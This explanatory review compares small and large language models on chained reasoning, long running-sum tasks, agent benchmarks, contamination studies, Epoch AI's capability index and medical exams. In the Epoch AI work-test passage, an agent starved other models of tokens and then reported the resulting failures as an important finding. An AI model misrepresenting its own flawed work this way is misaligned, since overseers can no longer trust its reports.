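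Two 1.5-billion-parameter models show how much training can matter. Both scored 83.4% on single problems. On problems given together, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 42.5%, while L1, a model trained to keep its reasoning short, scored 73.2%. Pan and colleagues found that models that did badly often spent too many tokens on the first problem. Small models also tended to repeat themselves endlessly or run out of space, which accounted for about half of one 7-billion-parameter model's errors on AIME problems. Raising the limit on output length made almost no difference to scores.

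*R-Horizon* (2025) found that problems are harder still when they depend on each other. It linked contest problems by making a number in each one depend on the previous answer, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. It also found that larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2023 American school contest. The expected score is the square of the single-problem score, as in the formula for Δ. It is approximate because a few of the 40 problems weren't suitable for linking.

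| Training | Single problems | Expected on pairs | Actual on pairs | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2 | 81.4 | 48.8 | −32.6 |
| More training on single problems | 95.9 | 92.0 | 55.0 | −37.0 |
| More training on linked pairs | 94.1 | 88.5 | 80.6 | −7.9 |

Despite its long reasoning, this model did far worse on linked pairs than its single-problem score would predict. More training on single problems slightly widened its reasoning gap, much as instruction tuning had done for the small models of 2024. Training on linked pairs removed about three quarters of the gap without adding any parameters.

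The small-model penalty persisted in the open reasoning models of 2025, but its size depended heavily on how each model had learned to reason. The penalty may be smaller in the best small models of 2026, whose developers train them on longer tasks. Testing Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max on the same linked problems would help settle this. The problems would have to be harder than those in GSM8K, since both models would probably solve nearly every pair of GSM8K problems.

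## Long tasks made of simple steps

Chaining two easy problems was enough to separate some small models from large ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to much longer tasks. They argue that short tests understate how useful larger models are, because a lead of a point or two on single steps can become a large one over many steps.

### From step accuracy to task length

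Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. The horizon length, H, is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate, s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model with 98% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 34 steps at a 50% success rate, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 34.

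| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/(1−p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Each doubling therefore takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. Going from one step to two requires raising accuracy from 50% to 71%, while going from 32 steps to 64 requires raising it from 97.9% to 98.9%.

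The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that this kind of language model was doomed, because pᵗ shrinks towards zero on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic but emphasise how much a small improvement in p helps.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If either assumption is wrong, the horizon can change a lot. A model with 99% accuracy that corrects half of its errors would last about 138 steps instead of 69. If its accuracy instead fell by 0.1 percentage points with each step, it would last about 29.

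### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues measured horizons directly with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

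The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first step. The larger models stayed accurate for far longer than the smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

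That is much worse than the formula predicts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% should last 69 turns, and a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95.5%. So the later steps must have been harder than the first.

One reason is that the total starts at zero, so the first step only requires looking up a number. Near-perfect first answers therefore don't show that the small models had mastered the whole step. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. A one-step test that started from a total of, say, 57 might have revealed some of the difference between the models.

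Some of the errors were also in formatting. Most of the models broke the required format in about a tenth of their replies, and Qwen3-8B did so more often because it wrote out the whole sum instead of just the result. Smaller models made more of these errors, which probably exaggerates the effect of size a little.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate as they went on. For this measurement, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline therefore isn't simply due to early mistakes making all later totals wrong.

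They considered whether the conversation had become too long for the model to handle well or the model was imitating its own mistakes. To find out, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an error-free history had to come from length, and any further decline when they added errors to a history of the same length had to come from the errors.

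Both explanations were right. Larger models handled long tasks much better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors. But even in the largest models, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. Increasing size alone doesn't fix this, because larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

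Reasoning training did remove this effect, at least in this task. In their reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh.

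Simpler remedies were less reliable. Asking Gemma models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well because the model needs only the latest total for the next step. It may work less well in a programming task, where a decision from 50 turns ago may still matter.

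Larger models still had longer horizons when the models could reason and received ten words per turn. But reasoning had a bigger effect than size. Given all the words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could reliably add up no more than about six, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add up more than 100. GPT-5, the best model in the study, could add up 2,176.

Self-conditioning may also affect real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping task, the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are subjective judgements, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

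### Why several small models don't add up to a large one

Large models might be more reliable because they contain several internal routes to the same answer, so an error in one matters less. If so, asking a small model the same question several times and taking the most common answer might have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues tried this with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using as many tokens as it would have spent on step-by-step reasoning. It did only slightly better than with single answers and remained less reliable than a larger model that answered once.

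Voting is very effective against random errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of five answers would then be right 99.9% of the time, and the horizon would grow from about 14 steps to about 600. Voting produced no such improvement, so the small model must often have made the same mistake in several of its answers, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

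### A different ability or a different unit?

If the formula held exactly, a horizon would contain no information beyond the accuracy per step, because doubling the horizon would be equivalent to halving the error rate.

Even then, long tasks would help measure small differences in accuracy. On a test of 100 single steps, a model with 99% accuracy would make one error on average and a model with 99.9% accuracy would usually make none, so luck could easily hide the difference. On tasks of 100 steps, the first model would succeed 37% of the time and the second 90%.

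However, the experiments show that more than the unit changes. Accuracy fell over the course of the task, and it fell faster in small models, which a test of the first step alone could not have shown. The training experiment by Motwani and colleagues also suggests a skill beyond single-step accuracy, because training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%.

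*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* is weak evidence that small models can match large ones on long tasks. Most of its models, large and small, stayed accurate over chains of 128 rules, but the correct answer to every one of those questions was "True", so a model could score perfectly without following the chain. When the test included a contradiction and the expected answer became "Indeterminate", the ordinary models scored almost zero, including those with 24 to 27 billion parameters. Those scores aren't clear evidence of bad reasoning either, because the prompt had no instruction to use that answer for contradictions.

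The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and which appear suddenly above a certain size. Jason Wei and colleagues described them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the scoring rule. If accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow, the share of answers with all five digits right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the argument in this form, with a score of xⁿ that appears to jump suddenly when researchers test only a few model sizes.

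Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar on six tasks, where small models scored close to chance but further analysis showed improvement that the scores didn't reflect. So a strict scoring rule can hide the progress of small models, which would make benchmarks overstate the advantage of large ones.

There are good objections to this argument. In the survey's example, a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000, so counting correct digits is a poor measure of whether the model can add. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object to another smooth measure, the Brier score, which penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average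 penalty of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 25% has half that penalty, 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues found that, even with smooth measures, some abilities appeared abruptly once a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. A small model might also reach that level with enough training.

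On a 300-step task that nobody checks along the way, a model with 99% accuracy per step would succeed 5% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would succeed 74% of the time. For long jobs like this, it hardly matters whether the difference counts as a new ability.

### Can a program do the steps instead?

A model that can run code can write a short program to look up each word and add its number, rather than adding up 1,000 numbers itself. The program won't make mistakes, so a small model that writes it correctly will do as well as any large one. The running-sum test therefore overstates the advantage of size when models can run code.

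Sinha and colleagues respond that many steps are too vague to program. In booking a flight, for instance, a program can add up prices, but the model has to judge whether a long stopover is worth the saving. Choosing and calling the right tools also takes many steps, any of which can go wrong.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers evidence that a model can carry out a long series of tool calls accurately. In the paper, a model computed an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint of a piece of data, through tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The transcript ran to 196 steps. A model needs about 99.6% accuracy on each step to have an even chance of completing that many without an error. The method repeated the basic arithmetic operations and compared the answers. This voting helped here, perhaps because errors in isolated calculations are more random than errors late in a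 long conversation.

*LEAD* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models were much more reliable on long puzzles when given one isolated step at a time, and that shortening the conversation alone was not enough. A good harness can therefore make up for some of a small model's unreliability. But somebody has to divide the task into steps first, which is easy for a puzzle and hard for a vague request.

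### Small and large models on agent tasks

*LUMINA* (2026) compared the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in three simulated environments, and the larger model did better in all of them. At some task lengths a model got more than 60% of its steps right but almost never finished the task. This is consistent with the formula, which gives only a 0.6% chance of completing ten steps at 60% accuracy per step. Removing old parts of the conversation helped the smaller models but could hurt the larger ones, which fits the finding that small models have more trouble with length.

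*MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark of medical agents, provides a less certain example. Qwen3.5-9B and the older GPT-4o, whose size isn't public, both matched the reference solution's first action on about a third of tasks. Qwen3.5-9B matched the first two actions on 9.4% of tasks, compared with 17.8% for GPT-4o. These percentages imply about 107 tasks, so Qwen3.5-9B matched both actions on ten tasks and GPT-4o on 19, a difference that could be luck. An agent that found a different but valid solution would also count as failing to match the reference.

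The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

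These tasks are not just long lists of simple steps. METR says solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. By that standard, a running sum of 1,000 numbers is hardly a long task either, since ten people could each add up 100 of them.

The pattern of failures is different too. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run on every task of that length, it would pass all six runs on only one task in 64. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks and failed every run on another third. Its results depended mainly on the task rather than on random errors. A longer time horizon therefore seems to mean that a model can do tasks it previously couldn't, not only that it makes fewer random errors.

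Ratios of time horizons are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A plausible systematic error in the human times could also move the estimate for a single model by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

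METR's results are weak evidence about size in particular, because newer models also have better training. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were far from the best when released. This makes sense for tracking the best models but leaves few small ones to compare. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

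ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests everyday office and household tasks. An agent receives a short request and a workspace that typically holds nearly 200 files, including emails, receipts, outdated records and sometimes malicious instructions (Koc 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Ninety of the 100 tasks are scored against a list of criteria, about eight on average, and the agent must meet every required one. Errors therefore compound much as they do in a long task. An agent that met each of eight required criteria 94% of the time, independently, would complete only 61% of tasks.

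*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. A run cost $1.01 with Astra and $0.17 with Sol, according to *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026). If Sol is the smaller model, as its price suggests, this demanding test of long tasks shows almost no advantage for size. But neither model's size is public, Sol has a later version number, and a test with 100 tasks could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

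Repeated attempts again show that success depends heavily on the task. If Astra had a 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 95% of them and all three times on 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%.

Some failures also have little to do with the length of a task. In one task, agents picked the right restaurant for a group dinner in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice.

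## New copies of old tests, and public against private benchmarks

A longer or harder test measures a somewhat different skill. To find out whether small models score well because the questions are familiar, testers need new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of such questions modelled on the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Some small models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the best models of the time scored about the same on both.

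### How Scale AI copied GSM8K

The data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on building GSM1k. It hired people to write the problems and forbade them to use language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. Another person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. GSM1k contains 1,205 of them, a selection whose answers are about as large as those in GSM8K. Scale AI initially kept the problems private so that developers couldn't train on them.

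The copy seems to match GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. That is a small sample, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did slightly better on the new problems, so the copy is probably not harder.

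### Which models dropped

The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a Chinese model with 6 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-2, about half that size, fell from 56.6% to 50.4%. Nine of the ten models from the French company Mistral fell, by 1 to 3.5 points. Most of these drops could individually be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why nine of the ten models fell. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 92.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.5% to 89.0%.

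Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady scores of the best models. These models may have learned arithmetic well enough to solve new problems even if they had trained on the old ones, or their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for its largest model alone. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on only one model.

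Strong models also gain less from leaked answers. Suppose a leak lets a model solve a quarter of the problems it would otherwise fail. A model that would score 70% without the leak would gain 7.5 points, while one that would score 93% would gain less than two. A small drop on new questions therefore doesn't show that a strong model's training data were clean.

The models whose scores dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, fell from 78.8% on GSM8K to 74.8% on the new test. It was still about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.0%) and slightly above DBRX Instruct (72.6%), a mixture of experts with 132 billion parameters. GSM8K overstated Phi-3-mini's ability only slightly.

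The size of a model's drop also depends on the prompt. The main results come from a prompt with five worked examples from GSM8K's practice problems. With worked examples from elsewhere, Phi-3-mini's drop shrank from 4.0 points to 0.7, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 6.2 to 2.3. Perhaps GSM8K examples help these models most when the question is also from GSM8K. But one DeepSeek mathematics model changed in the opposite direction, from a rise of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. Its GSM8K score also jumped from 18.7% to 76.0%, so its results with the first prompt probably depended mainly on whether it used the right answer format.

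### The gap on old and new questions

If familiar questions hide the advantage of large models, their lead should grow on GSM1k. The table compares one small and one large model from each of seven families and shows the large model's lead in points. The last column repeats the comparison with the other prompt.

| Family | Total parameters | Lead on GSM8K | Lead on GSM1k | Change | Change, other prompt |
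|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 and 70 billion | 16.2 | 21.0 | +4.8 | +1.5 |
| Yi Chat | 6 and 34 billion | 24.8 | 29.3 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Xwin-Math | 7 and 70 billion | 25.4 | 28.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 and 14 billion | 8.6 | 10.6 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 47 and 141 billion | 21.2 | 21.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 7 and 70 billion | 33.6 | 31.7 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
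| Gemma | 2 and 7 billion | 33.4 | 30.6 | −2.8 | −2.0 |

The lead grew by an average of 1.4 points with the main prompt and 0.5 with the other one. Each individual change has a standard error of two to three points, so only the Llama result is distinguishable from chance, and it mostly disappears with the other prompt. Even if that result is real, the ratio between the two models' error rates changed little. The smaller Llama model fails 2.9 times as often as the larger one on the old problems and 3.1 times as often on the new ones.

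GSM8K may therefore have understated the advantage of the larger models by a point or two because its questions were familiar. Giving models several problems at once had a much larger effect, widening some gaps by more than 20 points. These results cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The best small models of 2026 have had far more training on mathematics, and GSM8K is too easy to test them.

### When a leak matters

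Scores can be inflated without a leak. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, because models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. The scores of models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop more on the new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36.

Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model that outsiders built from one of Mistral's, dropped by 7.2 points even though it assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its training revealed the correct chains of reasoning without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K test problems. A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training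 on similar problems, as Weibo did with VibeThinker-3B, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores highest on the test.

When test questions leak into training data, large models may benefit more because they can memorise more text. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by adding translation test items to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Leaking both the original sentence and its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The inflation was 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model. If both models have seen the test, the score gap can therefore overstate the advantage of size.

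Models can also forget leaked test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a model, the number of times a test question appeared in its training text, and the amount of other text it trained on. With about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, even a minor leak inflated scores. With more than five times as much text, the effect of including a question 144 times could vanish.

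Small modern models train on far more text than this. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 210 for the 70-billion one. If the results extend to models of this size, both would have forgotten a question that leaked early in training, and the smaller one would have had more chance to forget it. A question that leaks near the end is more likely to be remembered because little training follows it. Developers often save mathematics problems for that stage.

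These experiments don't support a general rule that contamination favours small models. When the same questions leak into both models' training data, the large model tends to gain more if the questions are hard for both, because it memorises more. The small model tends to gain more if the large one would have solved nearly all of them anyway. Deliberate preparation for a test favours whichever model received more of it.

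### How far behind are small models?

Another way to measure the gap is in time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because small open models may be tuned for benchmarks. The data stop in August 2025, so the current lag may be different.

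The scores that Epoch AI collected allow a rough check of that suspicion, because they include both exam questions (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro) and ratings from public votes on Chatbot Arena. If developers tuned small models for exams, these models should lag further behind in the votes than on the exams. The table shows each small model's lag in months, counted from when a leading closed model first reached the same score to the small model's release.

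| Small model | Parameters | Release | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | December 2024 | 3 months | 7 months | at least 18 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | March 2025 | 12 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 31 billion | July 2025 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |

Phi-4 fits the suspicion. It scored higher on GPQA-Diamond than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from six months earlier, but voters rated it below a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Gemma 3 shows the reverse, doing better with voters than on exams, and the Qwen model lags equally on all three measures. Developers can tune models to please voters too, so Gemma's result doesn't show that its exam scores understated its ability. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a single model's lag can range from 3 to 18 months depending on the test.

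A lag in months also doesn't directly measure the advantage of size, because it combines size with progress in training. On the trend Xiao and colleagues described, 6 to 12 months of progress would make up for a size difference of about 3.5 to 12 times. The difference between the best closed models and a model that runs on a graphics card may well be larger than that. If so, either small models have benefited from something else, such as distillation or tuning for tests, or the extra parameters add little to these scores.

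### Public and private benchmarks

Owners of private benchmarks don't publish the questions, so developers can't easily tune a model for them. If familiar questions inflate some models' scores, those models should do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 forum analysis looked for this effect by comparing open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones.

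The method divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds when it was released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same ones on 20 January 2025. Each of these shared thresholds counts as a delay of 4.3 months, dated to the release of DeepSeek-R1. The analysis leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached. It therefore estimates the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, which may differ from the time open-weight models will need to match today's best closed models.

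The analysis, based on about 110 such delays, puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public benchmarks therefore understate the delay by almost a factor of two. One would expect this if developers of open-weight models trained more heavily for public tests.

But the private benchmarks also test different skills. They include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and METR's long tasks, while the public ones include GSM8K and other exams. All three benchmarks that the analysis classes as "reasoning" are private. So the longer delay could come from the kind of task rather than the secrecy of the questions. GSM1k is a better test of the effect of familiarity because its new problems match those in GSM8K.

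Private testing may also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. To protect the questions, testers often use outside companies that run the models without keeping data, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. OpenAI, a closed developer, also had access to some of the private FrontierMath problems, which could have inflated its scores and made the delay look longer.

Open models can be larger than closed ones. Kimi K3 is open-weight and has 2.8 trillion parameters, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano is probably far smaller. The factor of two from comparing open and closed models therefore can't be applied to the advantage of large models over small ones. Measuring that would require the same calculation for small and large models, preferably from the same developers, and with public and private tests of the same skill.

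### What a single index leaves out

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C−D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster as capability increases. This method lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. An easy benchmark on which every model scores 99% has little influence on the order of the best models.

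Epoch AI finds that, on this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. That is close to the forum analysis's figure for public benchmarks. The delay varies by skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

The index also includes models of different sizes from the same developer. GPT-5 scores 150.0, GPT-5 mini 145.6 and GPT-5 nano 141.0, though OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 146.1, and its hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model from the same series scores 144.9. The larger model has eleven times as many total parameters but scores only 1.2 points higher, and each score is uncertain by several points. By comparison, the average gap between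 the best open-weight and closed models is 8 points.

That near tie may hide differences between skills, because the index describes each model with one number. If a large model is much better at recalling facts and slightly worse at contest mathematics, a single value of C can't represent both. Lee gives an example from two of the best models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and has a record score of 170 on mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

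### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Every benchmark in the index needs a scoring method that works for many models, which favours tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI has also tested models on jobs that its own staff do, such as planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). People graded the results against lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

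Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. None of their work was usable without revision, so this score doesn't mean they completed 65% of the job. Models may also meet the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a table might have missed this mistake.

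Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI. A high ECI score therefore doesn't mean a model can do this work unsupervised.

The two leading models on the ECI are two points apart on the index and tied on Epoch AI's work in the first round, so this round provides no evidence that the index missed a difference between them. But 11 tasks are too few to detect a modest difference. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so the tie would be compatible with a real gap of ten points. People also have to judge whether a chart is clear or a research plan is useful, so another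 organisation might grade the same work differently.

Another test of professional work shows how an overall score can hide a weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. As with the ECI, someone choosing a programming assistant by the overall ranking could make a poor choice.

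Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the sizes of these models, so these results don't measure the effect of size. Running Epoch AI's tasks on Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max would better test whether the index hides an advantage of large models, because those two have known sizes and belong to the same generation.

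## Medical exams, hospital tasks and invoice processing

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending patient records to an outside company, and few hospitals can run a very large model on their own computers. If exam scores predicted usefulness at work, a hospital could simply choose the small model with the best score on a medical licensing exam.

### Six pairs of models on medical questions

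In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. MedQA consists of patient cases from the US licensing exam, and MedBullets has similar cases written for exam preparation. MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian entrance exams that each test a single fact. In PubMedQA, the model judges whether the summary of a published study supports a given claim, answering yes, no or maybe.

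The larger models led by 8.7 points on average. The table shows the average scores of the six smaller and six larger models. The error ratio is the smaller models' errors divided by the larger models' errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smaller | Larger | Gap | Error ratio | Solved by all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | 303 | 71.3 | 84.7 | 13.4 | 1.9 | 33% |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 70.9 | 81.7 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 40% |
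| MedQA | 1,273 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 52% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 57% |

The gap in points shrinks as the share of questions that every model solves grows, which is consistent with saturation. Across the four benchmarks, all twelve models solved 1,448 questions and all twelve missed 107. Only the other 1,521 questions can separate the models, and the average gap would be 17.6 points on those alone. The compression is clearest on MedQA, where the gap is smaller than on MedBullets and MedMCQA but the error ratio is the highest of the four.

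On PubMedQA, small and large models made almost the same number of errors, even though no model scored above 82%, which should leave room for a gap. The best score has hardly moved since GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Some of the questions that every model missed depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", so disputed answers may keep the highest achievable score close to the current ones. The task also depends more on reading a short text than on recalling facts. DeepSeek's smaller model beat its larger one by 77.8 to 76.0, but the difference is nine questions out of 500 and could easily be luck.

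The multiple-choice format also narrows the gap in points. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices on the other three benchmarks, the average gap grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, and it grew in all six pairs. But the error ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3, because the larger models also began to make many mistakes.

### Why the small models differ so much

On MedQA, the smaller models scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, while the larger ones were all within 5.9 points of each other. One reason for the wider spread among the smaller models is that "smaller" only means smaller than the same developer's other model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 94.0%, is in the smaller group but has 284 billion parameters, ten times as many as MedGemma 27B, which is in the larger group.

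Training explains much of the remaining spread. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.9%, although they are almost the same size. The Qwen model came out 20 months later and reasoned at length, using more than three times as many tokens on the four benchmarks. The larger models were all fairly recent, and the best of them were close to the maximum score, so they had less room to differ.

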